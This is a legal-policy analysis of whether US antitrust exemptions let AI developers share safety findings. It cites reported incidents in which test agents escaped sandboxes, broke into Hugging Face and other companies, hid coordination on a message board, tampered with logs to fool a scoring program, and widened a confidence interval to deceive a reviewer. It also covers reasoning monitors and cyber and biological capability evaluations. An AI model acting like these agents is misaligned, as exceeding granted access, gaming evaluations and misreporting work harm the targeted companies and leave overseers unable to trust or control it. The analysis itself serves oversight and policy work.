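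All six runs involved test systems belonging to Irregular, a security firm in Tel Aviv. Because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, the models had internet access, although Anthropic had told them in their instructions that they didn't. In the most serious case, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real one.

Google had a very similar problem in May, when Gemini broke into three companies during another test run by Irregular. The first had the same name as Gemini's fictional target. Irregular told Google about the break-ins in late July, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* (2026). Google said it had informed the three companies and federal authorities, but it didn't tell the public until the Wall Street Journal asked in September. Its reason was that the break-ins had done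 no damage.

Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents involving Irregular, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* (2026). OpenAI said that its incident with Irregular was separate from the Hugging Face attack (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*).

### Whether a company's own model can be a threat

The definition of a cybersecurity threat depends on an "unauthorized effort". A plaintiff's lawyer could argue that OpenAI authorized the effort in this case, because it told its agents to attack software and turned off safeguards that might have stopped them.

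The better question is whether the owner of the attacked system gave permission. OpenAI can't authorise anybody to enter Hugging Face's servers. Google compared its own incident to a bug bounty exercise. Companies that offer bounties invite researchers to look for weaknesses in their systems and report them, but nobody had invited Gemini to do so.

The word "effort" fits a little less easily, because it suggests that somebody is trying to do harm. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). But the definition doesn't mention malice or require that a person carry out the action. The federal guidance also lets companies share malicious software, which can spread without anyone controlling it. Anthropic's models mostly believed that their targets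 were part of the exercise, but they were still trying to break into real systems.

The agents' early misuse of OpenAI's own systems was less clearly a threat. OpenAI had given them login details for a shared service, and at first they used those details to leave each other notes without breaking through any control. Similarly, employees who swap exam answers in a shared company folder break the rules, but may not be making an unauthorised effort to harm the system. Once the agents had used the message board to plan an attack, OpenAI could describe the board as an attribute of that attack. In May, the company would have had to rely on the agents' unauthorised internet access instead.

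### What a developer could tell its rivals

Companies can share most of what a possible victim needs, including the accounts where agents stored stolen login details, the servers they used and the way they got in. Anthropic sent this kind of information to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, after one of its models uploaded a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems. The victims of a runaway agent usually aren't the developer's customers, so a developer that names them is less likely to reveal its customer list than a cloud firm would be. The developer can also warn the victims directly, without naming them to its rivals.

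A faulty test set-up also appears to be covered. A sandbox is a security control because it is meant to stop agents from reaching systems they have no permission to use, so a software flaw that lets them out is a vulnerability. The mistakes in the Irregular tests should qualify too, because the definition includes weaknesses in a "process, or procedure". Anthropic admitted that more careful checks of every route to the internet, and live monitoring of the logs, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Another developer could use that information to check its own tests without knowing which unreleased model was being tested or when the developer planned to launch it.

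Companies can also share what the agents did inside Hugging Face's systems, because it is a method of attack. Whether they can share the agents' aims is less certain. METR concluded that the agents were trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. This probably counts as another attribute of the threat, because it helps defenders by suggesting that agents may target sites that hold test questions and answers.

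Other facts about the models' conduct are mainly useful to people who train models. OpenAI reported that its agents adopted goals from one another, while a few refused to take part. Anthropic found that the three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on, Claude Mythos 5 decided it was still in a simulation despite those signs, and a newer research model stopped. A security team doesn't need this comparison to recognise an attack, but a rival could use it to judge how well Anthropic's newer models behave. Anthropic warned against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents.

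Developers could share some of this information as part of a defensive measure, which the Act doesn't require to be "necessary" to describe anything. OpenAI found that a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran them with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Both techniques help detect or prevent unauthorised access to computers. To explain the monitor properly, a developer would have to describe the behaviour it looks for.

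Training details are much harder to fit into the definitions. OpenAI reported that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then reinforced it. It also believed the unauthorised messages grew out of training that allowed agents to cooperate. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that might have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

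A court would probably reject the argument that training is a "process" that helps to defeat a security control when it teaches a model to get around its limits. The wording allows that reading, but nearly anything that makes a model more capable could also help it to escape a sandbox, so rivals could trade their training methods under an exemption meant for computer security. A court might still accept that the exemption covers a warning that impossible tasks make agents more likely to break out. Details of how a company is training its next model might also be future competitive planning, which the prohibited-conduct clause excludes.

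A decision to pause work is the least likely to qualify. Hugging Face needed to know whether the attack was over, so OpenAI could tell it that the tests had stopped. But telling a rival how long OpenAI will delay its next training run doesn't help anyone stop an attack, and it reveals when a competing model is likely to be late.

OpenAI announced its pause in training publicly, but even public statements can lead to a lawsuit. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow development. Their evidence included public statements the companies' leaders made on a single day (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers didn't object to a company slowing down on its own. An agreed slowdown could count as a restriction on output, according to the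 law firm Holland & Knight, and CISA 2015 doesn't protect such restrictions.

### An incident without a break-in

A model can also mislead the people testing it without entering any system it isn't allowed to use. About 25 of the 44 misbehaviour incidents analysed in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) involved deception. In one example, which Anthropic had disclosed, an agent cheated on a task, considered how a human would review its work, and then widened a confidence interval, the range of uncertainty around a result, to make the answer look plausible.

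Other developers would want to know about this, because their models might do the same and their reviewers might miss it. But the definitions protect computers and data from unauthorised efforts, not people from false answers, and the agent had permission to write the answer. A way of fooling a reviewer would count as a vulnerability if the reviewer's job were to approve computer code before it ran on a company's network, because that review would be a security control. This reviewer was checking the accuracy of a statistical estimate, which has nothing to do with security.

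Whether the definitions cover an agent's deception can depend on how it deceives. According to Greenblatt, agents in the Hugging Face incident also tried to tamper with logs to trick the scoring program. Altering a log without permission damages the integrity of information on a computer, so companies could probably exchange warnings about it even if no agent had ever reached the internet. The exemption would not cover a warning about an agent that only lied in its final report, even if that agent deceived its testers for the same reason.

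METR has proposed that investigators of such incidents determine whether a model tried to deceive people, whether copies of it colluded, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour (The Decoder). The Act's definitions cover little of this information unless the incident also threatens a computer system. Antitrust law is much less of an obstacle when a developer gives the information to METR, which doesn't compete with it, than when it tells a rival. But the developer may then control what the rival eventually learns. OpenAI was able to redact METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, although METR said the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it had noted otherwise.

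### Whether antitrust law delayed a warning

There seems to be no public evidence that antitrust law delayed a warning in any of these cases. OpenAI blamed its own handling of early signs. The team that saw the message board in late May didn't make its significance clear to the leaders who responded to the July outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gave a similar account. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it connected the attack with its tests.

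Anthropic identified its three incidents on Friday 24 July and notified the victims and Irregular the following Monday. Google withheld information from the public, but gave a reason other than antitrust. The Just Security article argues that antitrust fears deter cooperation, but it mentions the Hugging Face attack only as a reason for the government to test models earlier.

Antitrust worries may have discouraged private conversations without the public knowing, since companies rarely publish their lawyers' advice. But those worries can't explain why the faulty tests continued through the spring. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open internet connection until July, so Anthropic couldn't have warned Google about it in April.

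The warnings then spread fairly quickly without a private exchange between rivals. OpenAI's public announcement led to Anthropic's review, Anthropic told Irregular, and Irregular said it notified "all relevant labs" in late July (Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests* (2026)). A testing firm is well placed to pass on such warnings because it works for several developers and competes with none. It would still need to be careful about what it shared, since competitors can break antitrust law by coordinating through a shared supplier.

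Developers probably have more reason to worry about liability for the break-in itself than about antitrust. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement when OpenAI came forward. The act's immunity from lawsuits doesn't cover the intrusion that an indicator describes. A developer that warns a victim may be giving the victim evidence for a lawsuit, and a wider antitrust exemption wouldn't change that.

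## Dangerous capability findings: sharing test results about a model

Developers also test models for abilities that nobody has yet misused. A dangerous capability finding usually describes something harmful that a model can do, how the testers measured it, how confident they are, and which safeguards reduce the danger. These findings are harder for antitrust lawyers than reports of attacks or break-ins, because they also describe a product that the developer intends to sell.

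### Two findings from 2026

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The institute, a British government body, gave the model two kinds of task. In the first, the model had to break into a test system and retrieve hidden text. It succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

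The second was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of the same model. This version finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation that the earlier version had failed. The models also scored higher when the institute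 allowed them to process more text. A rival told only that a model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts would learn little without knowing the model version, the text limit and the test conditions.

The second finding concerns biology. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card (a document describing a model's tests and safeguards) covering Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic uses the label CB-1 for abilities related to making known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 for abilities related to novel ones. It treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without its safeguards.

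Anthropic's conclusion is a judgement, with no single score comparable to the institute's 3 out of 10. Nobody can safely build a weapon to check whether a model's advice works, so testers have to infer the danger from substitute tasks. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, Anthropic uses tests run with people and automated tests, one of which involves designing RNA sequences.

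### A warning about a pathogen

Suppose developer A is training a model and finds that the model gives serious help with a pathogen. A tells developer B what it found, how it measured the help, which safeguard worked and when it plans to release the model.

| What A tells B | How the 2015 definitions treat it | What the prohibited-conduct clause adds | Does the exemption cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
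| The model gives serious help with a pathogen | Not an indicator, because the danger is to people | It may reveal plans for a future product | No |
| How A measured the help | Not an indicator or a defensive measure | It may reveal costs, if A says what the tests cost | No |
| Which safeguard worked | Not a defensive measure if it only blocks biological requests | Usually nothing | No |
| When A plans to release the model | Not an indicator | It is information about future competitive planning | No |

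Under the U.S. Code, a cybersecurity threat must endanger a computer system or its data. When someone asks a model about a pathogen in order to harm people, the model's computers keep working normally.

A could argue that the person had to defeat a filter, and that the filter is a security control protecting dangerous information inside the model. This is a reasonable argument for sharing a jailbreak, a way of making a model ignore its safeguards, but A's finding concerns what the model can do without a filter. The argument is also weaker if the information wasn't confidential, and a model may have learned its biology from published papers.

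Lawyers disagree about how far the act reaches. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, saw "some merit" in the argument that the existing wording covers relevant research that developers share, though he recommended an express AI exemption. Just Security considers the act too focused on traditional cybersecurity to cover current AI risks. The argument for coverage has some force for jailbreaks and software flaws, but Just Security is right that the act is too narrow to cover the pathogen finding.

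The test method is probably the most useful item for B, which could run the same test on its own model. A set of biology questions doesn't detect a threat to a computer, so it isn't a defensive measure. A can still make the exchange much safer by sending the questions, which reveal little about its model, without the score, because a score from a particular stage of training shows how fast A is progressing.

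Whether the safeguard counts as a defensive measure depends on what it blocks. A classifier is a program that checks requests and blocks the dangerous ones. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card for those two models, lists biology, cyberattacks and the development of frontier models as the three subjects that trigger Anthropic's classifiers. A classifier that stops someone from using a model to break into a network fits the definition of a defensive measure fairly well, but the same software trained to stop questions about pathogens does not. The commentary also suggests that the classifier for frontier model development may be partly competitive, since it limits what rivals can do with Claude. If A and B agreed to use one like it, they would be jointly refusing to help companies that might compete with them.

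The prohibited-conduct clause would leave the release date unprotected even if the rest of A's message concerned computer security. B can test its own model without knowing A's launch date.

Under the rule of reason, a plaintiff would find it hard to show that sharing the biology questions harmed competition. Harm from sharing the release date would be easier to show, especially if B then changed its own release date.

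### A software flaw that a model finds

Suppose instead that A's model finds a flaw in a widely used server program. The flaw is a security vulnerability and the fix is a defensive measure, whether a person or a model found them, so A can share both with B.

The exemption covers sharing information about the flaw, but not necessarily about how good the model was at finding it. B can repair its servers without knowing which model A used, how long the search took or how often it succeeded. These details aren't necessary to describe the flaw, so A should leave them out.

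A score on a cyberattack test is harder to classify, because it describes an ability and a threat has to be an action. The test isn't a threat, since the AI Security Institute built the network and told the model to attack it. The techniques the model used may be methods of defeating a security control, so A could probably share them.

A might argue that the score is another attribute of a threat once attackers are using the model. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum's director said that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had already used advanced AI agents in operations ranging from reconnaissance to stealing data. The argument is much weaker for a model that A is still training, since no outsider can use it yet, but that is also when a warning would help B most.

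### News about a rival's product

If A says that its next model can plan a network attack or solve a difficult problem in biology, B learns what A will soon be able to sell. Companies that defend networks value cyber skill, and companies that develop drugs value biological skill. HLTH (2026), a health industry site, reported that the two Anthropic models had completed a complex gene therapy task. It said this could be useful for developing drugs but also raised concerns about biological security.

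Journalists treat such results as competitive news. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the institute's simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. The institute's May post reported three successes for GPT-5.5. Axios concluded that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected. An executive at either company could just as easily conclude that its lead over the other was shrinking.

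How much B learns from a result depends partly on whether B could have predicted it. Meserole argued that the latest models' cyber abilities followed a long-standing trend. In early 2025, researchers forecast that the best score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60 per cent to 87 per cent by early 2026. The leading models scored about 80 per cent at the start of 2026, and Mythos later scored 93 per cent. If progress is that regular, a private warning gives a competent rival little information that it couldn't work out itself.

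The institute estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then significantly exceeded that trend, though the institute couldn't tell whether this was a lasting change. Other developers most need to hear about results that depart from the trend, and those results also have the most commercial value.

Antitrust law doesn't treat every exchange of product news as harmful. A developer that learns it is behind may work harder, which increases competition, although people worried about safety may regret that. But if a few leading developers regularly tell each other how far their next models have progressed, each may see that it can slow down without losing customers. They could then spend less on research without agreeing to do so.

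Developers have reduced the problem by testing only models that are already public, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's models in 2025. Felstead suggests that they may have feared attention from regulators if they included unreleased models. A wish to protect trade secrets would explain the choice equally well, and there is little evidence for either explanation.

### When a common threshold limits output

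A finding often matters because a developer has promised to act once a model reaches a certain capability level. Antitrust law leaves each developer free to delay a release on its own. Developers that design a biology test together have agreed on how to measure a capability, which the rule of reason would usually allow. If they also agree not to release any model above a certain score until it has better safeguards, they have agreed to keep a product off the market.

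*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead 2025) discusses coordinated pausing, a proposal by Alaga and Schuett. A developer would notify its competitors when a model failed a safety threshold, and all of them would stop developing models of that type until they had dealt with the risk. Because the notification would trigger the pause, a plaintiff could treat it as part of an agreement to restrict output. Felstead (2026) thinks such a pause might be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could readily see it as an output restriction. Just Security warns that coordinated limits on release could even be a per se violation.

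The developers might argue that they were only setting a minimum standard of quality, as makers of other dangerous products do. The footnote on safety-related restrictions in *Professional Engineers* leaves some room for this argument. But customers would notice a delay of several months by every leading developer, and the rest of that opinion rules out public safety as a defense.

The older National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers little help. It guarantees that courts judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the plaintiff's actual loss. A joint programme of biological testing might qualify. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output, as Felstead notes, so it wouldn't protect a shared rule about when to release a model.

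### The Frontier Model Forum's private list

The largest developers already have a written list of what they may tell each other. In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information on frontier AI risks. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the six as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the agreement, they may share only three categories of information.

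| The Forum's category | Its examples | How much the 2015 exemption would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, deceptive inputs, corrupted training data | Some of it, where the flaw endangers a computer system or its data |
| Threats | Possible attackers, methods of attack, cyber threat indicators | Most of it |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; model autonomy | Very little, apart from attack techniques |

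The agreement's third category covers the pathogen finding, which CISA 2015 does not. But the agreement is a contract that binds only the companies that signed it, so a private plaintiff can still sue them and a court can ignore their categories.

The Forum also limits recipients to nine uses of the information, including testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents, and all must serve safety or security. These limits would help a company show that an exchange was not a cover for collusion. One permitted use, shaping "safety-specific" training, comes close to ordinary product development. A lawyer would want to know who decides when training is specific to safety.

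The Frontier Model Forum says a narrow list makes sharing more useful because it brings together the teams that work on each risk and spares them irrelevant reports. The Forum said in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that it had worked with members' lawyers for a year to define the scope and establish legal protections.

Less is public about what the companies have exchanged. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, updated in February 2026, says that members have shared information in the listed categories. Its specific examples are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to produce guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity requests that could have either legitimate or harmful purposes. None of these examples is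 a result showing that a particular model has a dangerous capability.

The Frontier Model Forum's public updates don't disclose the number of exchanges, who shared what, whether any company has described an unreleased model, or the rules on release dates. The Forum reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" without describing one. Felstead complained in 2025 that very few details of the mechanism were public. The Forum has since published the permitted uses, but outsiders still can't judge whether the third category is used regularly.

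The Forum's membership raises a separate antitrust question. According to Just Security, neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up is a member. A smaller developer could complain that its six largest rivals were exchanging valuable safety information that it couldn't get. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies, which would weaken that complaint. TruSTAR, the platform that the Justice Department cleared in 2014, was open to almost any firm in good standing.

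### What developers already publish

Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by publishing their findings. Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview on the day it announced the model, although it gave only selected partners access. Its biological conclusion about Mythos 5 and one of its safeguards were also public. According to HLTH, Anthropic sends many biology and chemistry requests made to Claude Fable 5 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

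Rivals can also learn a good deal about testing from system cards. MCNAIR traced what was apparently Anthropic's newest automated CB-2 test to the card for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May 2026. Developer B could find the same information without speaking to Anthropic, and so could a start-up outside the Forum, a customer or a regulator. This makes publication much less suspicious than a private exchange among a few large companies. B can often learn the first three items in the pathogen example this way, at least in outline.

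Some details are too dangerous to publish. Test results that list the questions a model answered about a pathogen might help someone make the pathogen. The Forum plans to distribute material too sensitive for public release, which is a good use for a private channel. The questions and prompts that draw out dangerous answers reveal relatively little about a company's business.

System cards are less useful for early warnings because developers normally publish them when they announce a model. B may want to know months earlier, when A's results are most commercially sensitive. As with the break-ins during tests, an outside tester could pass on the warning. With A's permission, the AI Security Institute could advise B to test for a particular biological skill without identifying A or its model.

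## The Schiff–Banks bill: a list of AI risks instead of a list of information types

The pathogen warning falls outside CISA 2015 because the act lists only kinds of information about attacks on computers. The Schiff–Banks bill lists six kinds of harm that AI might cause, and would let companies exchange any information relating to one of them. It would also let them agree to delay a model, which the 2015 exemption does not cover.

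### From proposal to bill

In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI argued that cautious company lawyers were unlikely to let ordinary employees of rival developers cooperate without guidance or a safe harbor, according to Just Security. By the end of May 2025 the Law Reform Institute had drafted a statute modelled on the 2015 exemption. Felstead printed its main provision in his 2025 paper and thought it had considerable merit. The draft would have let companies exchange information or assistance "relating to a frontier model risk" to prevent, investigate or mitigate that risk. It kept much of the 2015 wording but defined the protected information by its relation to a risk instead of by the 2015 act's list of cyber threat indicators.

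The draft also let the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise have protected, though companies would still have been safe from damages.

In March 2026 Felstead suggested either adding an AI exemption to CISA 2015 or passing a separate law. Schiff and Banks chose a separate law, with advice from the Law Reform Institute, whose members wrote the Just Security article. They first filed their text on 13 July 2026 as an amendment to the Senate's defence bill, and the Congressional Record printed it in full. Ten days later they introduced a revised version as a standalone bill, S. 5105. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, led it in the House.

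### The six risks

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* defines a covered risk as the potential for AI to do at least one of the things below. A "covered nation" means China, Russia, North Korea or Iran.

| Covered risk | Example |
|---|---|
| A covered nation, or a body it owns, controls or directs, steals, distils, weaponises, trains, develops or deploys AI in a way that significantly threatens national security | A Chinese state laboratory copies a model's skill at finding software flaws |
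| AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | A model gives serious help with a pathogen |
| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a likely significant impact on security or public health | A model that controls a power grid shuts it down |
| AI substantially reduces the ability of the people responsible for it to oversee, test, control or switch it off | Agents escape from a test and hide their messages |
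| AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above | A model designs a more dangerous successor |
| AI is open to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of the other harms, or that benefits a covered nation | Intruders can reach a model's weights |

Under CISA 2015, a lawyer can often decide whether a company may share information by looking at the information itself. An attack signature, for example, is a defensive measure no matter who sends it. Under the bill, the lawyer would first ask whether the information relates to a listed risk. That test is usually easy to pass because courts tend to read "relating to" broadly. The lawyer would then have to determine why the company is sending the information, which is harder.

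The bill also has no equivalent of the word "necessary", which limits every kind of indicator in the 2015 Act. A company whose model found a software flaw could therefore tell a rival how quickly the model found it, because a model that finds flaws quickly might help someone build a cyber weapon.

The list of harms is closed, however, and it leaves out fraud, sexual images of children, and chatbots that encourage users to harm themselves. The second risk covers only certain weapons, so developers could not use the exemption to discuss a model's help with ordinary explosives unless another listed risk applied. The July amendment would have covered damage to infrastructure that threatened national economic security, but the sponsors removed those words from the bill. The bill might therefore not cover a faulty AI system that stopped card payments for a day.

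### Comparing the two laws

| | CISA 2015 | Schiff–Banks bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who may share | Private entities, including publicly run utilities | Private entities and state, tribal and local governments |
| What they may share | Indicators, defensive measures, and assistance against a cybersecurity threat | Any information or assistance relating to a covered risk |
| Purpose | A cybersecurity purpose | Good faith, and an AI security purpose as the exclusive purpose |
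| Duties of the recipient | Secure the information and obey the sender's lawful limits | Use it for AI security and keep internal controls against other uses |
| Burden of proof | The exemption does not specify | The company must prove good faith and purpose |
| Injunctions | No special rule | The Attorney General may seek one in certain cases |
| Public disclosure | Keeps what companies give the government out of public records | Keeps notices of agreed delays out of public records |
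| Protection from other laws | Immunity from suits, including privacy suits, over indicators and measures | None |
| Expiry | 11 December 2026, unless Congress renews it | None |

The bill's text does not limit it to American AI companies, although its sponsors describe it as a measure for them. A university, a testing firm or a private company based abroad could also use it. Unlike CISA 2015, the bill defines "assistance", and the definition includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one developer could lend another computing power to test its safeguards.

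An action still has an "exclusive purpose" if no more than "an insubstantial part" of it serves another purpose. That test works well when a message has separable parts, such as a long technical warning with one remark about sales, but badly when a single act serves two purposes. If two developers exchange a distiller's network addresses, for example, the whole list protects both national security and their own revenue. A court could treat protecting revenue as a side effect or as a substantial purpose.

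The duties on recipients are meant to stop a developer from asking for a rival's safety results and giving them to its product team. A recipient that did this would lose its protection, but the sender apparently would not. Safety information can be hard to keep separate from product development, because a developer that learns how a rival made a model refuse dangerous requests may improve its own product by doing the same. The bill does not require companies to remove personal information.

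The burden of proof applies in "any action or proceeding" under antitrust law, so an employee facing prosecution by the Justice Department would have to show that they more likely than not acted in good faith. Courts generally make anyone who claims an exemption prove it, so the difference from CISA 2015 may be smaller than it looks in the table. But the 2015 act also requires courts to promptly dismiss suits over indicators, and the bill does not.

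The bill would protect companies only from antitrust law. A developer that shared its customers' prompts with a rival could still face a privacy suit, which CISA 2015 would prevent if the prompts counted as indicators.

The bill's sponsors tried to close a gap in the 2015 exemption, which may not cover state antitrust laws that are stricter than federal law. The bill would treat state laws as consistent with federal law "to the extent they do not conflict". A stricter state law arguably does not conflict with federal law, because a company can obey both by sharing nothing, so the exemption would cover that state law. But a state attorney general could argue that a state law conflicts with federal law when it forbids what Congress allows.

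### Customer lists and future plans

The limits on the bill's sharing exemption repeat the prohibited-conduct clause in CISA 2015 but omit the clause's last two items, customer lists and information about future competitive planning. The July amendment also omitted them.

Because the rest of the list is nearly identical, a court would probably conclude that Congress dropped the two items on purpose. Dropping them makes sense because developers need to compare suspicious accounts to find distillers, and a warning about an unreleased model reveals something about a future product. Under the 2015 wording, the most important warnings would often be unprotected.

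Despite the omission, companies that shared a customer list or launch date would still have to show that they were doing so for AI security. Including a launch date that the rival doesn't need would look commercial. CISA 2015 doesn't exempt the date, whatever the purpose of sharing it, but under the bill a company could argue about its purpose or claim that the date was an insubstantial part of a long safety report. A plaintiff would answer that one date can be worth more to a rival than the rest of the report.

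### Agreed delays

The bill's second exemption would let companies agree to delay or limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI, if they do so exclusively to reduce a covered risk. Before starting, they would have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

This provision has no precedent in CISA 2015, which protects only exchanges and assistance. It would also change the law far more than the sharing exemption would, because most exchanges of safety information are probably already lawful under the rule of reason, whereas a court might treat an agreement to hold back products as a per se violation.

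The companies would not need the department's approval. The bill sets no waiting period and no limit on how long the delay may last. In 2025, Felstead proposed amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to allow safety pauses through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. The bill provides for some review but does not require transparency or a time limit. The notice would stay secret, and the department could use it only in deciding whether to seek an injunction. Read literally, that restriction would stop the antitrust lawyers from telling the government's biological weapons experts what the companies had found, though the companies could tell them directly.

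The department's power to stop an agreement also shrank during the drafting. Under the July amendment, companies would have lost the exemption if the Attorney General determined that they were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". That would have made the exemption hard to rely on, because one official could remove it. Under the bill, once companies have proved their defence, the Attorney General can get an injunction only by showing that their conduct is likely to increase AI security risks overall, not just that it harms customers. If three developers in good faith delayed a model that hospitals wanted, the department could not stop them by showing that patients were worse off, unless the delay was also likely to increase those risks.

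The limits on price-fixing, boycotts and the rest apply only to the sharing exemption. Companies still couldn't fix prices under the delay exemption, because a price agreement doesn't delay or limit AI. Boycotts are less clear, because developers that agreed to refuse service to a list of suspected distillers and notified the department could argue that they were limiting the "use" of their models. Senator Adam Schiff's office says boycotts would stay illegal, but the bill's text guarantees this only for information sharing. A court might avoid the problem by reading a limit on use as a limit on what a model may do, not on who may buy it.

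The sponsors have said little about this part of their bill. Schiff's summary lists sharing and assistance as the only things companies could do, although it says they must notify the department before "any coordinated action". The press release, Sen. Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), mentions sharing threat information and coordinating defensive measures, but not delays.

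### Distillation, the July incident and the pathogen

| What developers might share | Does the bill protect it? |
|---|---|
| Signs of distillation by a Chinese state body | Yes, if it significantly threatens national security |
| Signs of distillation by a private Chinese company | Doubtful, unless China controls or benefits from it or the copied skill is itself dangerous |
| Signs of distillation of ordinary skills by a company in a friendly country | No |
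| How agents escaped from a test and avoided monitoring | Yes |
| How training encouraged them to do so | Probably |
| An agent's misleading report about its own work | Doubtful |
| A human mistake that gave a model internet access | Doubtful, but CISA 2015 probably covers it |
| A pathogen finding, the test method and the safeguard | Yes |
| The release date of the model | Doubtful, unless the developers are arranging a delay |
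| A chatbot's harmful advice to a suicidal user | No |

The main argument about distillation under CISA 2015 is whether copying a model through its answers threatens a computer system. The bill would settle this by counting "systematic querying" designed to reproduce a model's abilities as "unauthorized access". That would probably include querying by a customer with a genuine account, which is a serious obstacle to coverage under the 2015 act.

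The remaining difficulty is that the companies Anthropic accused are developers, not government bodies, so Anthropic would need evidence that China owned, controlled or directed them, or that the access was for China's benefit. Otherwise it could argue that the copied model would help people make weapons. That argument applies to distillers from any country, but it would be weak if the model had only learned harmless skills, such as writing better customer emails. Developers could probably exchange information before they knew who was responsible, because the permitted purposes include identifying and investigating a risk.

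The July attack on Hugging Face fits the fourth risk well, because the agents had escaped from their test environment. Developers could share anything relating to that loss of control, so the exemption would probably cover the training methods that CISA 2015 leaves out. That would help other developers, who need to know which kind of training produced the behaviour. It would also bring the exemption much closer to ordinary product development.

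An agent that lies about a statistical estimate is a harder case. The fourth risk mentions deceptive activity, but the AI must "substantially reduce" somebody's ability to oversee or evaluate it, and one false confidence interval may not do that. A developer could reply that the definition covers a "potential", and that a habit of misleading reviewers could make testing worthless. In the tests run by Irregular, the models had internet access because of a human mistake and had not evaded any control. For those tests, developers would do better to rely on CISA 2015, which the bill would leave in place.

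All the technical parts of the pathogen warning qualify. The developer would not have to prove that its model had crossed a particular threshold, because "evaluating" and "testing" a risk are permitted purposes. Two developers could therefore compare results they thought were inconclusive. If they then decided that neither would release a model until it had a better safeguard, they would need the delay exemption and would have to notify the department.

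### The sponsors' case

Schiff and Banks present the bill mainly as a defence against China. In their summary, they argue that developers are the first to see distillation attacks and that legal uncertainty discourages them from responding together. The White House has also accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

Just Security makes a fuller argument that distillation can move a dangerous ability from a model with safeguards into one without them. American developers usually keep their best models on their own computers, where they can monitor users and block dangerous requests. Chinese developers often release theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones in cyber ability in 2025, and 4 to 7 months behind by mid-2026.

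The article also gives the best reason for protecting agreements to delay releases. A developer can limit a new model to trusted customers, but if a competitor sells a similar model to everyone, distillers will use that one. Government testing raises the same problem. A recent executive order called for a voluntary 30-day government review before release. A developer that wanted to allow more time might lose customers to rivals that did not, so developers might be willing to wait only if the others did too.

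This argument depends on nearly every leading developer joining. The bill would permit a joint delay but not require one, and a single company that refused to take part could defeat the delay.

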